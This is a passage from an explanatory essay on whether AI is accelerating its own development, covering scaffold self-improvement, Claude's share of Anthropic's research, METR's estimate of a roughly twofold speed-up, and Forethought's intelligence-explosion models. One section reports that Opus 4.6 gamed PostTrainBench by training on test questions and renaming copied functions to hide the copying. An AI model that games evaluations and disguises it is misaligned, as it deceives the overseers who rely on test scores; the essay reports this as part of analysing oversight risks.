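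Researchers have kept finding gains from scaffolds. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) lists several systems that raised PostTrainBench results by organising the agent's work better, for instance by sharing useful data between attempts or making planning and evaluation separate steps. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), a survey, describes a coding agent that rewrites its own tools while working on a problem. So the limit is probably some way above the first scaffolds people tried. A better test of Ord's argument would be to keep one model fixed, run a self-editing system until it stopped improving, and repeat with a stronger model.

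His argument is weaker if the fast loop feeds a slower one. RSI-Dojo generates training tasks so that a model can learn to train models without relying on a scaffold. Novikov and colleagues similarly suggest training the next Gemini to do unaided what the current one can do only with AlphaEvolve's search. Each new model would then start out more capable and could support a better scaffold. But the pace would depend on how long it takes to make a new model, and companies that automate their whole research process hope to shorten that time.

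Genewein and colleagues add that frictions usually slow self-reinforcing growth into an S-shaped curve, and that nobody knows at what point this will happen in AI research. The slowdown seems likely to come early only in the scaffold loop.

### What short cycles do to the response window

A company could complete a scaffold loop in days on a model it had already released. As with copying, outsiders would see no new training run. Pre-release safety tests could also be out of date by the end, because they would have measured the model's abilities with an older scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench in about two weeks without any change to its parameters. Developers could allow for this by testing models with the best scaffolds available and retesting whenever the scaffold improves substantially.

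Faster rounds also leave people less time to check each change. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced about six new versions a day, which a small team could read. At one version a minute, the team would have 1,440 to read each day. Zhang and colleagues isolated their agents, recorded every change, and found no harmful behaviour. They still warn that a loop guided only by test scores could amplify bad behaviour over generations.

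PostTrainBench is a reason to take that warning seriously. Rank and colleagues used another language model to look for cheating, and it flagged Opus 4.6, the best performer, in 12 of 84 runs. The agent had trained models on test questions or close imitations of them, and in one case it added a suffix to the names of copied functions, which made the copying harder to spot. The researchers gave flagged runs the untrained model's score. If a self-improvement loop kept whatever scored highest, any cheating that escaped the check would pass to the next generation.

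Large improvements still come with new models, which arrive months apart. That interval could shrink if agents learned to make broad improvements to a model's parameters in hours. An agent that matched the developers' score of 51.1% on PostTrainBench within the benchmark's ten-hour limit would be an early sign of this, especially if it could then improve the model it runs on.

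## AI building its successors at Anthropic

Developers can improve a scaffold in days, but the largest gains still come from new models, so the speed of a takeoff would depend heavily on how much AI can do to build its successors. The best-measured case is Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself*, by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, gave figures for Claude's part in the company's research. Five months later, the evaluation group METR published an assessment after studying Anthropic's internal data.

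### The parts of the work that Claude does

To build a leading model, engineers write the code, set up the computers and monitor the training runs, while researchers choose the experiments and interpret the results. In Anthropic's first years, people did all of this themselves. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 coding agents wrote and edited whole files. By mid-2026, agents could run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents.

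In spring 2026, Claude and the staff divided the work roughly as follows:

| Part of the work | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing goals | Suggested next steps during a project | Decided which problems were worth working on |
| Designing experiments | Designed every experiment in one safety project | Chose that project's question and how to score it |
| Writing code | Wrote most of it | Directed and reviewed it |
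| Reviewing code | Looked for bugs in proposed changes | Reviewed it too, and became a bottleneck |
| Running experiments | Matched or beat skilled people on well-specified ones | Set the aim and the measure of success |
| Judging results | Used them to plan the next experiment | Decided which to trust and when to abandon an approach |

In one case, a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes, and confirmed a fix in about two hours. This would normally take two to three days. On tasks this open-ended, Claude's success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. But a Claude model judged the results, and the mix of tasks may have changed.

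### What the company's figures measure

In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase. Before Claude Code, the company's coding agent, launched in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The figure counts lines, so it doesn't measure how difficult or important they were, or how much thought went into the requests behind them. The count is probably not an overestimate, because Anthropic can't trace every line Claude writes and some of the remaining lines come from automatic tools.

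In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded that this was not yet true even at Anthropic. The company's leaders now put its share at 90% or more if scripts and experimental code are counted, so the prediction seems to have come true at Anthropic, but late.

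In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years.

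Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate how much eight times the code increases research output. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double the amount of both. An eightfold rise in code would then be impossible, so researchers must be using extra code in place of other work, perhaps by running more experiments and thinking less about which to run. Economists often assume in such cases that output is proportional to the geometric mean of the two inputs. Eight times the code and the same amount of other work would then give √8, or about 2.8, times the research.

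All the models Kwa tried gave a gain of more than twofold, on the assumption that the code is as good as before, line for line, and no wordier. Some of his colleagues disagree with the conclusion. A reader replied that when code takes little effort to write, a team can test more ideas and still find good ones about as often as before.

Employees' own estimates are higher. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggested that an outside group run such surveys instead.

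There are good reasons to discount self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median gain in the value of the work was only 1.4-fold to twofold. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-2025 trial in which AI tools made experienced programmers about 20% slower. In an attempt to repeat the trial with newer tools, many programmers refused to work without AI. Those who stayed were probably the ones who gained least, so the new data likely understate the benefit. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff and found problems with the sample size and the framing, and a missing answer that the company had counted as a "no".

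### Tests of research skill

Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The progress between models is impressive, but, as with AlphaEvolve, the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

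In the safety project, a team of Claude agents looked for ways to have a weaker model supervise a stronger one. The project's scale ran from 0%, the weak supervisor's own performance, to 100%, the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. The agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 of computation. The result didn't carry over cleanly to full-sized models, and research problems rarely have such a clear scale.

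Claude's judgement about what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked it for a next step. A second Claude model, which was also shown how the session ended, rated Mythos Preview's suggestion better than the researcher's 64% of the time. The figure was 51% for the best model from five months earlier.

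But the researcher had chosen badly in all of these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions beat the researcher's choice only about 20% of the time. So in early 2026 Claude could often help correct a researcher's bad choice, but it would have been a poor replacement for a researcher who was choosing well.

Favaro and Clark reply that good judgement may matter less than people think. Ideas such as the Transformer, the network design behind today's leading models, come years apart. In between, researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it, which Claude does well. This is a strong argument that AI can speed up research under human direction, but a weaker one that AI could soon do research without people, because choosing well matters more when experiments are easier to run. Anthropic already has far more new ideas and projects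 than it can pursue.

### METR's estimate of the acceleration

Lines of code and staff opinions reflect the effort going into new models, while METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether the models were improving faster. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's researchers worked inside the company from 12 August to 29 October, with combined hours equal to roughly 2.5 full-time jobs. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the researchers saw scores for unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to the models or Anthropic's internal systems.

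The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index places models and benchmarks on a single scale of ability and difficulty, based on which models do well on which tests. A simple average would mislead because different models take different tests and old tests become too easy. An explainer, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, says Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. To look for acceleration, analysts fit one straight line to the earlier scores and another to the later ones, and compare the slopes.

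METR compared progress since October 2025 with progress between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

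Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old pace, making nearly two years of progress in one year. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty within one method of analysis. The low end of the second row is close to no acceleration.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent climb look steeper than it was. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make their scores less reliable than Anthropic's. The published data aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

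METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but calls this substantially uncertain. Taken literally, that figure would mean that without AI's help, Anthropic would now be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old pace. METR thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Lorica reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change.

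### A single jump or a steeper trend

Mythos Preview did unusually well on benchmarks when it appeared in spring 2026, and one exceptional model can make a trend look steeper. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considered several ordinary explanations. The result might be a fluke, or Anthropic might have caught up after lagging behind. The company might also have increased training compute by an unusually large amount, since Mythos cost about five times as much to use as earlier models. Such an increase would bring future progress forward, but Anthropic couldn't keep increasing compute at the same rate.

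Scores from unreleased models are evidence against a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos and no other change. But the internal models that followed continued the steep climb, and the newest data raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

There may have been both a one-time jump and a steeper trend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, fit the points quite well. This would still be a substantial acceleration, though smaller than METR's central estimate. Scores from a few more models should help settle the question, because a single jump affects the trend less as later scores accumulate.

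### Benchmarks and real research

METR's conclusion applies only to well-specified tasks. Epoch AI looked for acceleration across the industry and found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Developers can train models directly on such tasks, so progress elsewhere may be slower. Work can also pass an automatic check without being useful. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed SWE-bench's tests. Anthropic's figure of 80% is better in this respect because it counts only code that the company accepted.

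A second line of evidence is the growth in models' time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. METR's report *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) found that horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

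Anthropic's essay gives the older doubling time as seven months, so the pace has roughly doubled by this measure too. The agreement is limited evidence because both results depend largely on tasks with clear answers. But Kinniment and colleagues also found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score.

OpenAI has released more detail about how it uses AI in its own research. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'*, reported that the company said in September 2026 that its agents did three days of work for every day its human researchers worked. This would quadruple research output only if a day of agent work were as valuable as a day of human work and nothing else slowed the projects.

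OpenAI published a follow-up in November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference. They completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. Some researchers were using up to $23,000 of agent computation a day, and OpenAI still described people as central to AI development.

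If agents succeed about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, their time horizon in OpenAI's own research is about a tenth of the 27 hours METR found. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, shows that the gap is much wider when agents have to succeed 80% of the time. He extrapolates from benchmarks to a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models in September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work, so OpenAI's estimate must be about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the horizon in OpenAI's work grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts.

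He considers two replies to his argument, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and that some of the tasks in the company data may be impossible. Impossible tasks could make the 80% level much harder to reach. If 15% of tasks have no solution, an agent that solves 90% of the rest succeeds on only 76.5% overall.

Naam's evidence is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a 27-hour horizon can reliably do three days of research. It is weaker evidence against METR's estimate for Anthropic, which concerns the rate of improvement rather than the level reached. An agent that fails often can still speed up research if people can spot its failures quickly. The slow growth inside OpenAI is stronger evidence against METR's conclusion, but four months of data from another company aren't enough to refute it.

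### The missing evidence and the share sale

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could publish its main conclusions and say where they depended on evidence missing from the report. Mowshowitz lists what METR's staff saw, including data on each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of how much AI speeds up its work, and forecasts for a future model.

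Mowshowitz infers that the full case for acceleration is stronger than the published one. That may be right, but METR also writes that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers on both sides remain very uncertain. Outsiders can examine the published index scores but not the reasons for attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress, and he wants AI companies to compete on openness.

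The timing gave another reason for suspicion. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, and investors might pay more for a company whose product helps build its own replacement. Fortune (2026) had already remarked on the timing of the June essay, which called for a way to pause AI development just as the company prepared for the sale. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic invited METR to do the assessment. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for such work, but AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

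Anthropic's earlier statements don't fit well with the idea that it was exaggerating for investors. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the private version of the same report put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible, so the public description was the more modest one. A greater weakness of the AECI measurement is that Anthropic supplied the data and most of the benchmarks, so nobody outside the company can repeat it.

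### One doubling or many

The estimate of 1.9 compares the average pace in two periods. It doesn't show whether the pace is still rising. If it doubled once and stayed there, progress would be fast but steady. If it doubled again every year, the difference would soon be large:

| Years since the pace first doubled | Progress if it doubled once, in years at the old pace | Progress if it doubles again every year |
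|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6 | 14 |
| 4 | 8 | 30 |

After one year the two columns are identical, which is roughly the position of anyone reading METR's report.

The pace of progress could also depend on how capable the models are. If it doubled again after every two years' worth of progress at the old pace, the next doubling would take 12 months and each later one would take half as long as the one before, as in Chalmers's speed explosion. At a real company, some bottleneck would eventually stop this acceleration, but a fast takeoff would need only the first few of these doublings. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that the simplest extrapolation of this kind leads to superintelligence within a year.

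Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, also argues that even a single lasting doubling would require a great deal from AI. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to three times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and AI doesn't supply more of it. If labour and experiments matter equally, making algorithms improve three times as fast requires nine times the labour. Given the uncertainties, Cotra puts the required increase in labour at four to nine times.

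That would be enough only for the first months. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the labour has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for today is about ten times the labour, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day. Staff at Anthropic informally report a gain of about 12 times.

The estimate is very sensitive to the starting figure. If overall progress is only 1.4 times as fast, as in METR's calculation for all developers, and algorithms and compute previously contributed equally, the same reasoning gives a little over three times the labour. The estimate's match with the staff's own figure is weak support, because people judge their own gains poorly. In either case, if progress stays faster than before while ideas get harder to find, AI's contribution must still be growing.

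According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic removed the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic itself has described human code review as a bottleneck, because people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. Favaro and Clark think the most likely outcome is that AI does most of the development work while people continue to set the direction and judge the results. Todd's more aggressive extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, quoted by Mowshowitz, has Claude leading the research by mid-2027 and doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

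### How late the measurement came

The faster trend began around October 2025, but the public had no outside measurement of it until METR's assessment appeared in November 2026. By then, Anthropic had made progress that would have taken about two years at the old pace. It made nearly five months' worth during the eleven weeks METR spent at the company. METR also thinks it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

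Outsiders could hardly have measured the change in pace sooner, because the public models' scores were consistent with a single jump and the evidence against one came from models that Anthropic had not released. A yearly assessment might be enough if the pace doubled only once. If it keeps doubling, each year's delay would matter more than the last, and the whole period for responding could fall between two reports. Companies could shorten the delay by publishing index scores for their internal models every quarter, without inviting outsiders in or releasing the models.

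## Forethought's model of whether each generation comes faster

Two opposing effects determine whether Anthropic's faster pace is a single doubling or the start of many. Better AI can do more of the research on the next system, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones to make. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses a standard economic model of research to weigh these effects in a scenario where AI does all the research at an AI company while the number of chips stays the same. Progress would then have to come from software, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data and scaffolds. A software intelligence explosion is a sharp, self-reinforcing acceleration from better software alone.

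Whether each generation comes faster depends on r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times software doubles in quality when research effort doubles. Suppose r is 1.4. When software doubles in quality, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. That is enough labour for 1.4 further doublings at the old pace, so the next doubling comes sooner. If r is 0.7, the extra labour doesn't make up for the problems getting harder, and the next doubling takes longer.

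### The formula

Chan and colleagues write the model as

speed of improvement in A = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of the software and E is the effective amount of research labour, counting both people and AI. The exponents λ and β represent the two opposing effects.

The pace of research scales with the number of researchers raised to the power lambda (λ), as in the estimates for a workforce of copies. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace if λ is 1, but makes it only 1.4 times as fast if λ is 0.5.

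Beta (β) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, improving good software by 10% takes no more work than improving bad software by 10%. If β is 1, each doubling of software quality halves the percentage rate at which the same researchers can improve it.

Full automation links A and E. If A measures how cheaply AI runs, doubling A lets a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so E is proportional to A. Replacing E with A and dividing both sides by A gives

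percentage growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is a constant. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, it stays the same. Because r is λ divided by β, progress speeds up when r is above 1.

The link is less certain if A measures how efficiently developers can *train* AI. More efficient training gives a company better researchers, but not more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that a doubling of A is still worth twice as many researchers, which they call potentially questionable.

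### An accelerating case and a slowing one

Chan and colleagues work through an example with λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements take to double training efficiency. Each later doubling takes about 76% (2^(−0.39)) as long as the one before.

For comparison, suppose λ is 0.7 and β is 1.0, so r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes about 1.23 (2^0.3) times as long as the one before.

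| Doublings completed | Total improvement | Time taken if r is about 1.4 | Time taken if r is 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2-fold | 4.5 months | 4.5 months |
| 3 | 8-fold | 10.6 months | 17 months |
| 5 | 32-fold | 14 months | 3 years |
| 7 | 128-fold | 16 months | 5 years |
| 9 | 512-fold | 17 months | 9 years |

In the accelerating case, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months, and the formula gives infinite quality at 19 months. Chan and colleagues say this can't happen, because researchers have to solve some problems in sequence and chips can only run so fast. At some point r must fall below 1, but nobody knows how much progress would come first.

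Both cases start from today's pace, so they leave out any jump in speed when AI takes over the research. At first, that jump could matter more than r. An r below 1 rules out an explosion, but the first year could still be very fast. If automation immediately made software progress eight times as fast, the slowing case would fit more than three years of software progress into its first year, and progress at the end of that year would still be slightly faster than today.

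### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. If both triple every year, r is 1.

Improvement in software efficiency is hard to measure, and the estimates of its doubling time that Forethought collected ranged from 25 days for systems that play the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% interval of five to 14 months. The cost of running them halved every 3.6 months, though cheaper chips and lower profit margins contributed. Forethought settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency. At that rate, efficiency probably grew faster than research effort, which would put r above 1.

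Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated r for three areas of AI research in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). Chan and colleagues report that the central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. But the 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, and only the last excludes values below 1.

Even the central estimates lead to very different outcomes. If β stays at 1.01 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 31 months when r is 1.2, but after less than nine months when r is 1.9.

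These estimates may be too low. Most cover only the first stage of training, so they miss gains from later training and scaffolds. They also treat better researchers as equivalent to more researchers, which may undervalue gains in ability.

The main reason to think they are too high is that computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some ideas help only with enough of it. The Transformer, for example, brings large gains in big training runs but fairly small ones in small runs. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that algorithms for the first stage of training improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. They also describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only up to a limit set by training compute. In that case, if compute stopped growing, AI would stop improving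 once it reached the limit, no matter how many AI researchers were working on it.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area, which could make the estimate too high or too low. A narrow definition of the area leaves out people in neighbouring fields who contributed, and a broad one includes people who didn't.

New information from Anthropic suggests that algorithms have contributed more to AI progress than outsiders thought. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, and public estimates of their training compute have usually been too high. Outsiders generally credit algorithms with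 whatever progress training compute doesn't explain. If they overestimated the compute, they gave algorithms too little credit, and r may be higher than they thought.

But researchers also use a great deal of compute to find better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its 2024 research compute on final training runs and most of the rest on experiments. So even a model that takes little compute to train can depend on a huge amount of compute for the experiments behind it. Kaplan himself calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. His account weakens the objection about training compute but not the one about experiments.

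### How much progress could fit into a year

An r above 1 means that progress accelerates, but not how far it goes. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) therefore adds two more quantities to the model: the jump in speed when AI takes over the research, and the distance to the point where software can't get any better. It gives these probabilities:

| Progress, in years at the recent pace | Within one year | Within four months |
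|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

These are years of overall progress. Forethought assumes that half of recent progress came from software and half from compute, so three years of overall progress from software alone would require six years' worth of software progress. The forecast holds compute fixed, so any growth in compute would add to the total.

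For the jump, Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times the labour. Forethought expects this to make software progress between two and 32 times as fast, with a median of eight. Part of the evidence is a survey of just five AI researchers, who guessed that overall progress would be between two and 20 times as fast.

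The eightfold figure fits poorly with the λ of 1.40 in the earlier example. With that λ, 900 times the labour would make progress nearly 14,000 times as fast, far faster than any of the surveyed researchers expected. A λ of about 0.3 would give the eightfold figure. The historical estimate of 1.40 probably includes gains from growing compute.

A smaller exponent also means slower acceleration after the jump. Forethought's median for r is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. With an exponent of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling takes about 97% as long as the one before, compared with 76% in Chan and colleagues' example. In Forethought's middle case, progress therefore jumps sharply and then continues at a nearly steady pace, whereas Chan and colleagues' example accelerates rapidly without an initial jump.

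The initial jump in speed could produce the three years of overall progress by itself. If software progress ran at eight times its earlier pace for a year, that year would bring eight years of software progress at the earlier pace, which is equivalent to four years of overall progress. The returns therefore only have to be high enough to keep the pace from falling too soon.

Whether ten years of progress could happen in one depends much more on the limits of software. Forethought guesses that training could become between a million and 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶) times as efficient before reaching those limits. Effective compute, which combines chips and algorithms, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so those gains would equal six to 16 years of progress at that rate. In the model, r falls by the same amount with each doubling of efficiency, reaching zero at the limit. If r starts at 1.2,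 it falls below 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, and progress begins to slow after one to three years' worth of gains. Ten years of progress in one would usually need a higher r, a distant limit and a large jump.

Three years of progress took AI from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent page, to the first ChatGPT. Six years of progress would multiply effective compute by a million. Forethought quotes an estimate that this could turn 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top experts into 30 million superintelligent ones that think four times as fast. But nobody has measured how much effective compute separates AGI from superintelligence, so the model can't be used to calculate the probability of a fast takeoff directly.

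### The charge of false precision

Critics objected that the forecast was far more elaborate than the evidence behind it. The paper is about 40 pages long and is based on thousands of simulations, but some of its most important inputs are guesses. One guess is that the brain's way of learning could become three to 30 times as efficient. A critic asked why the upper figure wasn't 300, or three million, since the known laws of physics hardly rule those out. Readers might take the formal presentation as a sign of strong evidence.

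One of the paper's authors replied that the model is only four lines of code and that most of the paper is spent estimating its inputs. Explicit numbers let other people see the assumptions and try their own. The paper gives its results to one significant figure and warns readers not to trust the exact numbers. But the author accepted that the limits of software were especially uncertain and that a much wider range for them would be reasonable, which would make the most extreme outcomes more likely. He also removed the word "exactly" from the paper's description of what it forecast.

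The objection weakens the 20% figure much more than the 60% one. Three years of progress would stay within even Forethought's lowest guess at the limit, while ten years would exceed many of its guesses. The 60% figure depends mainly on the size of the jump, and there is little evidence for that either. Researchers could test it, though, by giving some teams much more AI labour and the same number of chips.

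### Is the loop strong enough now?

All these estimates concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues instead tried to work out whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to keep speeding up without any more people, chips or other outside inputs.

They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index itself, whereas METR used AECI, Anthropic's internal version. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Their calculation goes as follows:

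1. Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, including experiments as well as people. The return to research is therefore about 1.
2. Tripling algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to a model's score.
3. To keep up the pace with no extra people or chips, those seven points must make the research effort three times as productive.
4. That works out at roughly 15% for each point.

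If each point adds more than 15% to productivity, progress accelerates by itself. To estimate how much a point adds now, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. There was no clear evidence then that AI made programmers more productive. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff said it made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, which was too little for progress to accelerate by itself.

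This is a rough calculation, and fairly small changes to the inputs can reverse the result or make it much stronger:

| Assumption | Gain needed per point | Actual gain per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithms improve tenfold a year instead of threefold | 7% | 9% |
| Labour accounts for only half of research effort | 15% | 4% |
| AI makes staff 1.4 to 2 times as productive, not 4 times | 15% | 2% to 4% |

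All three changes are plausible. The tenfold figure is a 2026 estimate for all parts of model development, while the threefold figure is older and covers only the first stage of training. Labour is not the only input to research. The range of 1.4 to 2 comes from METR's survey of technical workers, and Cunningham and colleagues themselves think the fourfold figure is very likely too high.

Nine per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the latest models probably add more per point than earlier ones. Cunningham and colleagues therefore don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, but they would need much better data to tell. AI companies publish almost nothing about how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI, and the division is changing quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research compute used to run coding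 agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

### Cotra's extrapolation and Naam's objections

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the futurist and novelist Ramez Naam uses Cunningham and colleagues' model to argue that an explosion is not close. He estimates that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. This roughly matches the last row of the table, where the gain per point is between a seventh and a quarter of what it needs to be. He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology, and he notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

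Cotra reached a very different conclusion six weeks later, after METR found that Anthropic's pace of progress had roughly doubled. If AI already lets researchers do a year's work in about a month, better AI should soon let them do it even faster, which is the basis for extrapolating to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation doesn't require an unusually high r. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace doubles each time software advances by about a year's worth of progress at the old rate. But r has to be above 1 and stay there until AI is superintelligent.

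Cotra and Naam agree that ideas get harder to find and that research labour must keep growing just to maintain the pace. Naam concludes that AI companies may need better AI merely to avoid slowing down. Cotra concludes instead that AI must be contributing a great deal, since Anthropic has sped up despite the harder problems.

Naam and Cotra disagree mainly about how large AI's contribution is. Naam relies on the modest results of AI agents in OpenAI's research, and Cotra relies on METR's assessment and on what Anthropic's staff say. METR's results are strong evidence against Naam's further claim that there were no signs of acceleration. They are weaker evidence against his main argument, because a one-time rise in AI's contribution could double the pace for a while even if the loop were too weak to raise it again.

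Cunningham and colleagues' threshold can be used to test the two views. The staff's estimates of their own gain rose from about fourfold in March to about 12-fold in the autumn. This tripling would meet the 15% threshold if the models had improved by about seven points or less in the meantime. But these are self-reports, and tripling labour raises research effort by less than a factor of three. Measured results from several successive models would be much more convincing.

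Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes a position between the two. Tom Davidson co-wrote both of Forethought's papers on software, and he now divides the feedback loop into three links:

- **From better models to more research labour.** This link is much stronger than he thought, because about two years' worth of progress on AECI seems to have added a great deal of labour.
- **From more labour to more research effort.** This one is only slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, so a shortage of compute hasn't made extra labour useless, but it could still limit progress later.
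- **From more effort to better models.** This is a bit stronger, since some of the recent speed-up probably came from progress being easier than expected.

METR's result matters even if AI didn't cause the speed-up. Unless hiring or experiments also grew much faster than before, the same effort must have produced more progress, which strengthens the third link instead. Davidson thinks an explosion is now more likely but that it "could still go either way". Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) are more confident, and say in the title of *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that an intelligence explosion will probably happen in 2027.

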